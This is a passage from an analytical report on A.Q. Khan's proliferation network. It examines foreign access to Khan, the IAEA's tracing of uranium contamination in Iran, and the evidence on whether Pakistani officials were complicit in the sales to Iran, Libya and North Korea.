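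Pakistani officials disputed that any such request had been made. In June 2006, The Washington Times (2006) reported that Washington was pressing Pakistan to let UN inspectors question Khan, after inspectors found new traces of enriched uranium on equipment from an Iranian military site. Ten days later, unnamed sources in "a key government institution" said that no Bush administration official had ever asked for access to him, according to Dawn's *US has not sought access to Qadeer*. The two stories may both be true, since Washington could have supported the IAEA's request without making its own. But the sources' denial does contradict the report about Rice.

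The best evidence that the United States itself asked to question Khan comes from September 2010, when Cameron Munter, nominated as ambassador to Pakistan, told the Senate that he would raise again "our repeated requests to have our people be able to interview Mr. Khan", according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nomination* (2011). The words "our people" show that Washington had sought its own access as well as backing the IAEA. Munter did not say when the requests began. Together, the accounts suggest that the United States had made no request by the end of March 2004, probably made one in March 2005 and had made several by 2010.

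That removes most of the contradiction between the March 2004 statement and the May 2005 judgement in the Congressional Research Service's report. Musharraf ruled out any outside investigation on the day of the pardon, and for at least the next eight weeks the administration accepted his refusal without testing it. Pakistan was under the most pressure during those weeks, because Libya's disclosures were recent and the administration had not yet granted the ally status or delivered the new aid.

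Khan was not the only case in which Washington held back. In January 2004 American agents arrested Asher Karni, a trader who had shipped switches usable in nuclear detonators to a businessman in Islamabad. The Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to send investigators to Pakistan, but the State Department, not Pakistan, reportedly blocked them.

### Why Pakistan refused

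Pakistan publicly maintained that outsiders had nothing to add. In May 2006 a Foreign Office spokesman, Sohail Mehmood, said that Pakistan had investigated thoroughly and "shared all the information with the IAEA and relevant countries". He told Dawn, in *Foreigners access to Dr Khan ruled out*, that Pakistan would look into anything new but would not let foreigners question Khan.

Pakistan's domestic politics were also a reason. Opposition parties were already calling the investigation an American plan to strip the country of its nuclear weapons, and Hamid Gul, the former intelligence chief, predicted that Washington would use the affair to gain joint custody of them. Letting Americans question Khan, a national hero, would have seemed to confirm these suspicions.

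Khan could also have embarrassed people in power. He had reportedly told a friend and a senior investigator that several army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of his dealings with North Korea. In January 2004, Pakistan barred its nuclear scientists from leaving the country. It said it wanted them available for questioning, but many people believed it was trying to keep them away from foreign investigators and journalists.

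A less discussed reason is that Khan knew how Pakistan itself bought nuclear parts on the black market. He had built the network to supply Kahuta, and Pakistan was still buying restricted parts abroad in 2005. That year the Congressional Research Service quoted an American official who said that Pakistan might help to stop components from reaching Iran but would never help to block its own purchases. If so, Pakistan could have lost some of its suppliers if Khan had answered questions about them honestly. It would have had this reason to refuse access to him even if no general had known of the sales to Libya, so the refusal is weaker evidence of official guilt than many critics supposed.

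### "A closed chapter"

Pakistan freed Mohammed Farooq, the last of the detained KRL staff, in the spring of 2006 and declared the case closed. Khan remained under house arrest until 6 February 2009, when the Islamabad High Court declared him a free man under an agreement with the government, which kept the terms secret. The State Department, which had imposed sanctions on him a month earlier, said he was still a serious proliferation risk. Hillary Clinton, the new secretary of state, said she was very concerned, and the White House wanted assurances that he would not return to proliferation. Pakistan still guarded him and limited his travel, and he was still asking the courts to lift the restrictions in the last years of his life.

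By the time of Munter's hearing, Khan had become a lower priority for the United States. The senators spent most of the 73 minutes on floods, roadside bombs and a law authorising $7.5 billion in civilian aid over five years. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican, raised Khan in the last question of the morning, noting that Khan was out of house arrest and still a hero to Pakistanis. Munter admitted that the United States had not made much progress and called the task "a very tall order". He wanted to present access to Khan as important to everyone, not as a favour to America.

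Pakistan's Foreign Office spokesman, Abdul Basit, answered within two days that "AQ Khan is a closed chapter" and that only people "stuck in the past" still wanted to discuss it (Yousaf, 2010, *FO rules out foreign access to AQ Khan*). Khan died in Islamabad on 10 October 2021, aged 85, after an illness with COVID-19, and the government gave him a state funeral. There is no public record of an American or IAEA official ever questioning him.

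### What the customers and middlemen supplied

Most of what investigators know about the network came from sources other than Khan, and Libya contributed the most. The Arms Control Association credited Libya's disclosures with forcing Pakistan to investigate, and Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat at Bolton's hearing, said that Libya's documents had finally allowed Washington to prove Pakistan's central role. But Libya could describe only its own purchases, and it left some of those out.

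Bush had named Khan as the network's director and Tahir as his deputy. Tahir knew about shipments and payments to more than one buyer. Malaysia detained him in May 2004 and held him without trial until 2008. The police published an account of what he told them, but the New York Times reported in December 2004, a year after the BBC China was stopped, that American officials had not been able to question him either.

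The Tinners were more accessible. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had supplied Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco joined the business. Urs was the consultant who reportedly took the Malaysian factory's hard disc when he left. German police arrested him in October 2004 and later sent him to Switzerland, where the authorities also detained Marco and Friedrich. Swiss investigators found plans for centrifuges and nuclear weapons on the family's computers. Albright reported in June 2008 that the weapon plans included a design for a warhead that was more compact than the one in Libya's documents and small enough to fit on a ballistic missile.

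The Swiss government secretly ordered the files destroyed in November 2007 and announced this the following May. It said the plans were too dangerous to keep and that the NPT did not allow it to hold them. The IAEA supervised the destruction. The argument is partly convincing, because a digital bomb design can leak from a court archive as easily as from a smuggler's laptop. But the government destroyed much more than the bomb designs, and the prosecutors lost evidence they needed.

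The Tinners had also worked for the CIA. American newspapers reported in 2008 that the US government had urged the Swiss to destroy the files, partly to hide that relationship. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the Americans about the BBC China. Some copies of the files later turned up in the prosecutors' archive. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three men, and none had to spend more time in prison. The court used an agreed, shortened procedure, so there was no full trial at which witnesses might have explained how the network worked.

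The CIA's relationship with the family may explain why Bolton thought access to Khan unnecessary, since the United States could expect to learn a good deal from informants among Khan's suppliers. But engineers who made parts would not necessarily know what Khan had promised foreign governments.

### What remained unknown

Four questions outlasted the investigations.

**Was there a fourth customer?** The New York Times reported in December 2004 that the administration and the IAEA had gathered evidence in the Middle East and Asia that the network might be much larger than they had assumed. Iraq is the best-documented candidate. In 1990 a middleman who said he represented Khan offered Iraq extensive help with nuclear weapons. *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010) reproduces an Iraqi letter from that autumn, which shows that the head of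 the weapons programme took the offer seriously and wanted bomb designs above all. The Gulf War, which began a few months later, ended the programme. The letter is good evidence of Iraqi interest but does not prove that Khan had authorised the middleman. German investigators also concluded by 1991 that Iraq had obtained information from Pakistan on melting uranium.

By the end of 2004, Pakistan had told Washington little new about where Khan got the bomb designs he sold to Libya. Kerr and Nikitin cite reports that China, Pakistan's closest supplier, had given it a complete weapon design, so Pakistan may have had a diplomatic reason not to answer fully. Inspectors could take away Libya's paper copy, but the Tinners' computers held electronic versions, and nobody could tell how many other copies existed or who had them.

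Press estimates of what North Korea received from Khan ranged from a set of drawings to 3,000 finished rotors. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges of both types. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that its officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. This showed that North Korea had an enrichment programme, which its diplomats had denied in January 2004, but not how much of the equipment or knowledge had come from Khan. American and IAEA experts also strongly suspected that the network had carried North Korean uranium gas to Libya, but the IAEA had not confirmed the gas's origin by 2008.

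The casings seized at Taranto were only about a fifth of those Libya's order required. It is unclear what happened to the rest, or whether anyone had made the rotors. A full inventory of the network's store in Dubai, where Iranian scientists had seen some of Libya's equipment, might have shown whether any components had gone to another buyer.

### Would Khan have told more?

In November 2004, Albright and Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made the most ambitious case for questioning Khan directly. They told members of Congress in a briefing on Iran that the IAEA would never learn how close the country was to a weapon without interviewing him, according to Dawn's *US experts want to quiz Dr Khan* (2004). This claims too much, because Khan could describe what he had sold but not what Iranian engineers had done with it since. There is a stronger case that questioning him could have revealed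 dealings his customers had concealed. In 2007, information that network members gave the IAEA revealed early Libyan contacts, including a meeting with Khan, that Libya had withheld even though it was cooperating and already had inspectors on its sites.

The first reason to doubt that questioning Khan would have revealed much is that he may not have told the truth. He had apparently written to his Iranian clients urging them to destroy some of their facilities and to tell the IAEA that their Pakistani contacts were dead. In his televised confession he said that the government had never authorised the sales. Yet according to The Washington Times (2010), he told his wife in a 2003 letter, written when he expected to be arrested, that the military knew all about them. At least one of these statements was false. There were similar doubts about the documents he later passed to Simon Henderson,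 a British journalist. One was a letter that appeared to show North Korea bribing Pakistani officers. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, questioned whether it was genuine, noting that it supported Khan's defence and made him look good.

Even a dishonest witness can be useful if investigators can check his answers against other evidence. Khan later claimed that his centrifuge help to Iran dated from 1989 or later, as part of a deal involving nuclear weapons. *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, cites his "long history of shading the truth" and notes that the IAEA had often dated the first assistance to 1987. Investigators had good records for Libya and partial ones for Iran, so they could have detected false statements about either country. They had almost no records for North Korea, where they most needed his testimony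 and would have had the most difficulty verifying it.

Officials also feared that pressing for access would damage other cooperation. Evidence from 2005 suggests that merely asking did little harm. Within about two weeks of Rice's reported request, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that Pakistan would send old centrifuge parts abroad to help the IAEA with its inquiry into Iran. The administration never made aid depend on access, so it is unknown whether Musharraf would have been as helpful if it had.

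Khan's silence probably did the least harm to the search for the missing components, because intermediaries had handled the deliveries and Tahir and the Tinners were likely to know more than he did. It did the most harm to the search for other customers. A completed sale leaves drawings, invoices and machine parts for investigators to find, but an offer that a government declined, or was still considering when the network collapsed, might have survived only in the memories of the people who made it.

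## What did the network's trail reveal about Iran, and how far did Pakistan help?

Unlike Libya, Iran kept its nuclear programme, and it disclosed its dealings with Khan's network in pieces, often after inspectors had found evidence against its earlier statements. The most serious dispute was over particles of highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) that the IAEA found at two Iranian centrifuge sites in 2003. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent and that the particles had come in on second-hand parts from abroad. If that was false, Iran had secretly produced or imported highly enriched uranium. Pakistan had material that could settle much of the question.

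### How Iran's account changed

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. It said it had developed the programme itself from published literature. IAEA centrifuge experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way. Iran also kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, until August, and renovated part of it in the meantime. The samples still contained low and highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

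Iran's story then changed three times in six months.

| Date | What Iran admitted | What it had said before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | It launched the programme in 1985 and received P-1 drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987 | Work began in 1997, from open sources |
| October 2003 | It tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002 | It had used no nuclear material; the missing 1.9 kg of gas had leaked from faulty valves |
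| January 2004 | It had also received P-2 drawings from abroad | Its October letter, which promised a "full picture", left them out |

Iran explained the last omission by saying that it had meant to report the P-2 work later, under a separate inspection agreement.

### Testing the dust

Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. The share of uranium-235 shows how highly enriched the material is. Uranium-236, which forms in reactors, suggests that the plant used uranium recycled from spent fuel. By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples in Iran, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes the pattern of isotopes in them.

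Imported parts carried particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched particles. Particles enriched to about 54 per cent were common on the imported parts and on rotors assembled from them. Particles of about 36 per cent lay mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that Iran had moved out of the workshop. Inspectors also found 54 per cent particles in the pilot plant's chemical traps before the plant had started operating. Some samples reached about 70 per cent, but samples from Kalaye and the imported parts contained practically no depleted uranium, which enrichment always leaves behind. This fitted Iran's claim that the enrichment had happened elsewhere.

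The next step was to compare the particles with uranium from the place where the parts were made. Pakistan at first supplied only information. From this, the IAEA judged in November 2004 that some of the highly enriched particles had not come from the country that made most of the parts, which it did not name. It asked to take its own samples there. It also swabbed warehouses in another country where, according to Iran, the network had stored the parts in the mid-1990s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) records that those samples contained no nuclear material, so they neither confirmed nor refuted Iran's account.

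Pakistan had earlier refused to provide samples of its weapons-grade uranium, diplomats said in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. It also would not let inspectors into its plants, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. It then agreed to send old centrifuge components abroad for testing in March 2005, within weeks of Washington's decision to sell it F-16 fighters.

The tests supported Iran's account. In August 2005 a senior Western diplomat said they had traced the highly enriched uranium on the parts to imported equipment, according to the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005). Washington had alleged that Iran made the material itself. Another diplomat said the particles seemed to have come from Pakistan, though this still needed some corroboration (Dawn's *Tests appear to back Iran on N traces*). Pakistani officials reviewed the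 findings with the IAEA that month, before the agency reported to its board (Dawn's *Islamabad, IAEA review findings on uranium*).

The match was good evidence that Iran had bought contaminated machinery, but it did not rule out secret enrichment by Iran. A particle that matched a Pakistani component very probably came from Pakistan, but one that did not match might still have come from a Pakistani machine that Islamabad had not sent for testing. Sampling at the Pakistani plants would have reduced that uncertainty.

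In November 2005 the agency was still analysing the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. Lewis (2005), on the Arms Control Wonk blog, pointed to the low-enriched traces on Iranian-made parts and quoted a diplomat who had said in February that this issue "will probably never be solved". Iran could have spread the dust innocently by using the same quality-control equipment on imported and home-made parts. A small secret test programme might also have left similar traces.

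Inspectors later found uranium particles enriched to 36 and 54 per cent on vacuum equipment that Iran had stored at Lavisan-Shian, a defence ministry site that it bulldozed before they could visit. Iran again blamed the supplier, whom press reports widely identified as Pakistani, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The supplier may well have been the source of the contamination. But Iran also maintained that only its civilian atomic energy organisation had run the centrifuge programme, and the presence of contaminated equipment from the same source at a military site makes that harder to accept.

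### What the IAEA learned about the deals

The IAEA used Iranian papers, procurement records and interviews with both sides to reconstruct Iran's purchases. Its fullest account is in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). Iran said it had turned to the black market in the mid-1980s because its contracts with Western suppliers had collapsed after the 1979 revolution and other countries would not sell it enrichment technology. On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister that the centrifuge work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the plan five days later.

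Iran produced only one record of the network's 1987 offer, a single handwritten page. It listed a disassembled centrifuge, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, and equipment for turning uranium gas into metal and casting it. Iran said it had accepted only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges, and had bought other items on the list directly from other suppliers. Iran showed inspectors the page in January 2005 but did not give them a copy until October 2007. A month later, they still did not know who had written it.

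In the larger deal of the mid-1990s, Iran received components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second set of drawings, apparently a duplicate of the first. The agency concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Khan's network had apparently found another buyer for the Libyan stock held up in Dubai.

Iran complained about the quality of the P-1 parts. A former Iranian official said the network sent replacement bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor, in 1997. Iran counted 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999. At one of them, in Dubai in 1996, the network handed over a full set of P-2 drawings as compensation for the bad parts. Key members of the network confirmed this. Iran had earlier said it received the drawings in 1994, and then in about 1995.

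Inspectors questioned two of Iran's claims about this period. Iran said the network had made the first approach in 1993, which the agency could not confirm. Iran also said it had done nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002, when it hired a private contractor. But the contractor said he had modified the design soon after first seeing it, and in 2004 the agency found Iran's reasons for the delay insufficient. The contractor had also asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 machines and hinted at much larger orders. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that, at two magnets per centrifuge, this looked like more than small-scale research. The contractor said he had exaggerated the numbers to get a better price. By 2007 the agency had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts during the delay, and it had failed to substantiate an earlier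 lead.

### Fifteen pages on uranium metal

In the autumn of 2005, Iran let inspectors see more of the network's papers, mostly from the 1987 deal. They included 15 pages on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting and machining it into hemispheres. Two such hemispheres can form the core of a bomb. The power reactors Iran said it was preparing to fuel run on uranium oxide rather than metal.

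Iran said that the network had sent the document unasked. According to Dawn's *Iran cedes document to IAEA*, the American ambassador to the IAEA said the document raised concerns about weapons work and a European diplomat called it a "cookbook" for a bomb core, but other diplomats wanted more investigation first. The handwritten offer partly supports Iran's account, because it shows that the network was trying to sell casting equipment as part of a package, but it doesn't rule out that someone in Iran asked for the instructions.

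Iran gave the agency a copy in November 2007, and the agency sent it to Pakistan for an explanation. According to Inter Press Service, the agency reported in May 2008 that "an identical document exists in Pakistan" but did not say what else it had learned. This tied the papers to Pakistan but left open who had copied them, whether anyone had authorised the copying and which other customers had received a set, all questions that could have been put to Khan.

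The news agency also disputed the IAEA's statement that it did not know the full scope of the 1987 offer. It cited a book by two journalists who wrote that IAEA officials had interviewed Tahir in February 2005 about the Dubai meeting where the network made the offer. Tahir's account may have been useful, but he was describing a meeting from 18 years earlier, and an interview could not replace the missing paperwork.

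### What the agency closed

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to settle the remaining questions one by one. Within three months the agency concluded that Iran's answers about its declared P-1 and P-2 work were "consistent with its findings". As in Libya's case, this was not proof, and the agency said it would keep looking for corroboration and for anything Iran had left out. It also knew less and less about Iran's current work, because Iran had stopped providing some kinds of information in early 2006.

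The contamination question came next, in February 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear report on Iran is mixed*, Iran attributed traces of bomb-grade material at a research site to equipment from Pakistan, and ElBaradei said Iran had made progress on everything except possible weapons work. The question of the metal document remained open.

The IAEA returned to the document in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), part of the settlement that accompanied that year's nuclear agreement. It found no sign of work in Iran that it could trace directly to the document or to any weapon design from the network. It concluded that Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activity continued afterwards without coordination. It had no credible indications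 of such work after 2009.

These findings are compatible, because Iran could have run a weapons project without using Khan's instructions, or used them without leaving a trace. The agency had information that Iran had cleaned or disposed of the project's workplaces, and Iran refused to discuss metal work that it said was unrelated to weapons. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* objected that on most of the 12 issues the agency had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. The finding on the metal document is therefore better read as a lack of evidence than as proof that Iran did not use the document.

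### What Pakistan gave and what it kept

ElBaradei told the agency's board in 2005 that inspectors had made good progress on the contamination "with the active cooperation of Pakistan" (ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*). The praise was fair, at least for Pakistan's help with the contamination.

| Subject | What Pakistan provided | What it withheld |
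|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Information on its uranium, then old centrifuge components | Weapons-grade samples and visits to its plants |
| Khan | Summaries of his interrogation; reportedly, written answers | Questioning in person |
| Documents | Confirmation that it held an identical copy of the metal document | The investigation's own files |

The old components revealed little, because Iran and Libya had already shown inspectors versions of the same centrifuge. Swabs from a working plant could have shown how highly Pakistan enriched its uranium and what it used as feed. Questioning Khan and reading the investigation files could have shown which officers knew of the sales. So Pakistan helped to prove that parts had left the country, which it had already admitted, but withheld evidence about its arsenal and about whether the state was responsible.

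Pakistan limited access partly out of ordinary military secrecy. As a state outside the NPT, it had no duty to open its weapons plants, and few nuclear-armed states would let inspectors take swabs in theirs. Secrecy is a reasonable defence for withholding the plants and uranium samples, but a much weaker one for withholding the investigation files, which Pakistan could have shown the IAEA with the technical details removed.

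### From Khan's centrifuges to Iran's own

Pakistan was the source of most of Iran's enrichment knowledge and technology, according to evidence cited by the Congressional Research Service in 2005. Iran designed its main plant at Natanz around the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge design, and by November 2007 it was feeding uranium gas into 18 cascades of 164 machines, or 2,952 centrifuges. Inspectors had measured enrichment of up to 4 per cent there, and the plant was taking in less gas than they expected for its design.

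Iran's next generation of centrifuges relied less on parts from the network. The P-2 used a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, with bellows between its sections. Iran's contractor judged that the country could not make such cylinders, so he designed a shorter rotor of carbon composite, without bellows, and built seven of them. He told inspectors that he had found most of his materials inside Iran. In November 2007 Iran told the agency that it was running mechanical tests on a "new generation" of centrifuge. Its engineers had started from Khan's drawings and were by then changing the design to suit what Iranian workshops could make.

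## Was Khan acting alone or for the Pakistani state?

Pakistan maintained that Khan and a few subordinates had sold nuclear technology for their own profit, without the government's approval. Khan supported that account on television in February 2004 and withdrew it four years later. Pakistan kept its investigation files closed, and no Pakistani court examined who else had known. The available evidence that officials were involved is strongest for the dealings with North Korea, less clear for Iran and weak for Libya.

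There are four possible explanations:

1. Khan was a lone profiteer who deceived a state that had no reason to suspect him.
2. Khan was an unsupervised profiteer. Nobody above him approved the sales, but the state received warnings and failed to act on them.
3. There was official complicity. Some generals or ministers knew of the sales and allowed them, without any decision by the government.
4. The sales were state policy, decided by the people who controlled the nuclear programme.

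Different sales may have different explanations. It is also unclear who could have made selling nuclear technology state policy, because the president, the prime minister and the army chief all had some claim to control the programme and later disagreed about who had been in charge. If an army chief approved a sale without telling the prime minister, the sale would fall somewhere between official complicity and state policy.

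### What the army and the government could see

The army guarded KRL, and the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2005 that Khan could not have operated without some cooperation from the military. It reported that most proliferation experts agreed. Khan could have carried drawings out of the laboratory alone, but he would have needed help to get crates of centrifuges past the guards. In February 2004 Pakistan charged three retired officers, including brigadiers who had run security at KRL, and four civilian scientists. It released the last of the detained staff two years later without a trial.

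The guards may have helped Khan without knowing what he was doing. His official work included buying restricted goods in secret, so foreign middlemen and confidential shipments were normal at his laboratory, KRL. One of Musharraf's aides said Khan had a "completely blank check" there. Pakistani commentators who defended the state argued that KRL was closed even to civilian politicians and Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main intelligence service. If so, the government had left its most sensitive laboratory without independent supervision.

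The Pakistani state also had warnings. Several KRL scientists reportedly told officials about suspicious activities before the nuclear tests of May 1998. According to Squassoni, Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that in 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts, posing as missile engineers, were getting "secret briefings". In 2004 he had said he first suspected Khan in February 2000. A Pakistani inquiry in 2000 reportedly found tens of thousands of dollars in the personal bank accounts of KRL scientists, and Islamabad told Washington that the scientists had acted on their own. These warnings rule out the explanation that Khan was a lone profiteer for the sales from the late 1990s onwards, which include most of those to Libya.

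Export controls were weak too. In mid-2000 the government advertised a procedure for exporting nuclear goods, including enriched uranium and gas centrifuges. The Ministry of Commerce withdrew the notice within days. The State Department suggested that officials had taken the items from international control lists, which is plausible, since a government running a secret trade would be unlikely to advertise it. Pakistan's export rules also exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, so they might not have stopped a weapons laboratory from exporting.

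### Iran: General Beg and the dates

General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, is the officer most often accused of wanting to help Iran get the bomb. Henry Rowen, then an American assistant secretary of defense, recalled Beg telling him in January 1990 that without adequate American support "we may be forced to share nuclear technology with Iran". Robert Oakley, the American ambassador, reportedly said that Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, under which Pakistan would help Iran's nuclear programme in return for oil and conventional weapons. An aide to Nawaz Sharif, then prime minister, said that Beg had also approached him that year with a proposal to sell Iran nuclear technology. Beg denies all of this.

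Two American officials and a Pakistani aide gave similar accounts, so Beg probably favoured such a deal. He is less likely to have arranged the sales that investigators later documented, because most of them happened before or after his time as army chief.

| Date | Event | Who held office |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | The network offers Iran centrifuge technology; Iran accepts drawings and some components | General Zia ul-Haq, military ruler |
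| 1988–90 | Bhutto's defence adviser reportedly presses Khan to send Iran old P-1 centrifuges | Benazir Bhutto, prime minister; Beg, army chief |
| January 1990 | Beg's remark to Rowen | Bhutto; Beg |
| 1991 | Beg's reported remark to Oakley and proposal to Sharif's aide | Sharif, prime minister; Beg |
| 1994–95 | The network ships used centrifuges to Iran | Bhutto, prime minister again; Beg retired |

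The claim about Bhutto's adviser, General Imtiaz, has the same weakness, because the used centrifuges went to Iran several years after he stopped advising her. Imtiaz had died by the time the Congressional Research Service reported the allegation and could not answer it. The dates in Pakistan's briefing on Khan's confession, 1989 to 1991, fell almost entirely within Beg's term.

Pakistan and Iran certainly had some official contact. Pakistan reportedly signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1986, whose terms remain unknown, and Iranian scientists trained in Pakistan in 1988. But Iran's payments appear to have been private. Iran allegedly sent millions of dollars to foreign accounts held by Khan and Mohammed Farooq, the KRL director who was later detained. The Congressional Research Service's account of Beg's alleged bargain mentions no delivery of oil or weapons to Pakistan.

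The politicians and generals blamed one another. Beg said that the army controlled the nuclear programme only under military rule, and that Bhutto and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan were responsible for Khan. Bhutto said that Khan could not have acted alone and that she had refused several requests from officers and scientists to export nuclear technology. A former Pakistani nuclear scientist said that nothing moved in the programme without the army chief's knowledge. Beg and Bhutto, and perhaps the scientist, had reputations to protect. If Bhutto was telling the truth, her account would be evidence that officials were complicit, but also that exporting nuclear technology was not state policy while she was in office.

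The 1987 deal is the hardest to classify because no public record shows that the state had ignored a warning before then. Khan may have deceived his superiors, or Zia's government may have approved the deal as part of its cooperation with Iran. For 1994–95, the cash payments and the sale of stock that Libya had originally ordered suggest that Khan was acting as a businessman with too little supervision.

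### Libya: a commercial customer

Writers had alleged since at least 1981 that Libya helped pay for Pakistan's bomb in its early years, so a Pakistani government might have felt obliged to help Libya in return. But the later deals, with large profits and foreign workshops, looked like business. Khan accused army chiefs of knowing about his dealings with Iran and North Korea, according to accounts of his interrogation that reached the press in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's summary contains no similar accusation about Libya, although Khan would have had the same reason to spread the blame.

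The timing also makes state policy less likely. The weapon documents reached Libya when Musharraf was winning American aid and the removal of sanctions, and he would have risked both by helping the country build a bomb. But although he had removed Khan from KRL by then, he was still letting him travel abroad. For Libya, the evidence best supports the explanation that Khan was acting for profit without supervision. An officer could have been bribed, but no good evidence identifies one.

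### North Korea: missiles, cash and barter

KRL's missile trade with North Korea was official business. Pakistani officials viewed a prototype of North Korea's No Dong missile in 1992, and Bhutto reportedly visited Pyongyang for a day in December 1993. Many analysts believe she discussed missiles there, although she denied it. KRL based its Ghauri missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead about 1,500 kilometres, on the No Dong. By early 1998 intelligence agencies counted about nine flights a month from North Korea to Pakistan. Missiles and parts apparently also travelled on government-owned C-130 transport aircraft.

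Khan could therefore have hidden centrifuge parts among legitimate military cargo, and a guard or pilot would have had little reason to question a crate bound for Pyongyang. But the army is less likely to have been completely unaware of Khan's dealings with North Korea than of those with Libya. Officers handled the trade with North Korea, North Korean technicians came to Pakistan, and Musharraf by his own account suspected in 1999 that they were learning more than missile engineering.

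The alleged barter of centrifuges for missiles matters because it would indicate who benefited. Khan or his associates could have kept the money from a cash sale, but in a barter the army would have received the missiles, and someone with authority over the missile contract would presumably have agreed to the trade. Squassoni wrote that evidence of barter would "clearly implicate" the Pakistani military and government.

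Pakistan had a motive. In 1996 its foreign reserves fell to $773 million, about three weeks of imports, and it avoided default with help from the International Monetary Fund. More visits between the two countries followed in 1997, though the missile programme could explain them. Some observers argued that if Pakistan had paid in money, as Musharraf claimed, it should be able to produce evidence of the payments.

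Musharraf said in February 2004 that his investigators had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. He did not admit the sales to North Korea until his memoir, two and a half years later. Pakistan therefore took longest to admit sales to the customer that had the closest official ties to its army. It may have been hiding official involvement in the sales or just protecting its missile partnership with North Korea.

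### The letter signed "Jon Byong Ho"

In July 2011 The Washington Post published a letter, dated 15 July 1998, that appeared to come from Jon Byong Ho, the North Korean official in charge of arms procurement. Khan had given it, with other documents, to Simon Henderson, who passed it to the newspaper. The Post's report, reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*, quotes the writer as saying that "the 3 millions dollars have already been paid" to one Pakistani officer. According to the letter, a second officer had received half a million dollars and three sets of diamonds and rubies. The writer asked Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a North Korean envoy, to be flown back to North Korea on the plane that was delivering missile parts.

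Khan explained the payments in separate written statements. He wrote that in 1996 the North Koreans were complaining that Pakistan had not paid for some missiles, and that an officer suggested a kickback to speed up the money. Khan said he delivered $500,000 in cash to General Jehangir Karamat, who wanted it for secret army funds and then asked for more. He said the North Koreans offered another $2.5 million if Pakistan helped them with enrichment. Khan claimed he personally took the money to Karamat, some of it in a carton with fruit on top. Karamat, who became army chief in 1996, called the allegations malicious and untrue. The second officer, Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan, called the letter a fabrication.

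| For authenticity | Against authenticity |
|---|---|
| American government experts thought the signature looked authentic | After 1997, North Korean letters carried a date in the country's own calendar, and this one does not |
| A US intelligence official said it contained accurate details that few people knew | The English seemed too natural, and phrases such as "I am hoping" more South Asian than North Korean |
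| Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, said other North Korean letters he had seen also lacked letterheads | A careful official would not have recorded a bribe in writing |
| It contains details that contradict Khan's later excuses | It supports Khan's claim that generals approved the trade |

Tad Farrell, who ran a news site on North Korea, set out most of these doubts in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?* (2011). The point about South Asian English came from Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official. An unnamed analyst took the other side in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), asking why Khan would forge a letter that put him in charge of the shipments when he had been claiming that foreign suppliers acted independently of him. This is a good argument against a recent forgery, but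 a weaker one against a forgery made soon after his arrest in 2004. The Post could not independently verify the letter.

Even if genuine, the letter would prove less than Khan claimed. The Independent pointed out that it does not specifically mention nuclear technology, so readers must rely on Khan for what the "components" were. The payments suggest complicity by officials more than state policy, because nobody should need to bribe an officer to carry out a government decision. The Arms Control Wonk analyst thought the gems also suggested this, since a government would be unlikely to accept payment in diamonds and rubies. Khan's claim that the cash went to secret army funds would implicate the army as an institution, but that claim is not in the letter.

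His story also complicates the barter theory. If North Korea was chasing overdue payments, Pakistan had agreed to pay money for at least some of the missiles, as Musharraf said. The analyst suggested that Pakistan may have paid cash for the missiles but exchanged centrifuge technology for the factory that North Korea helped it set up.

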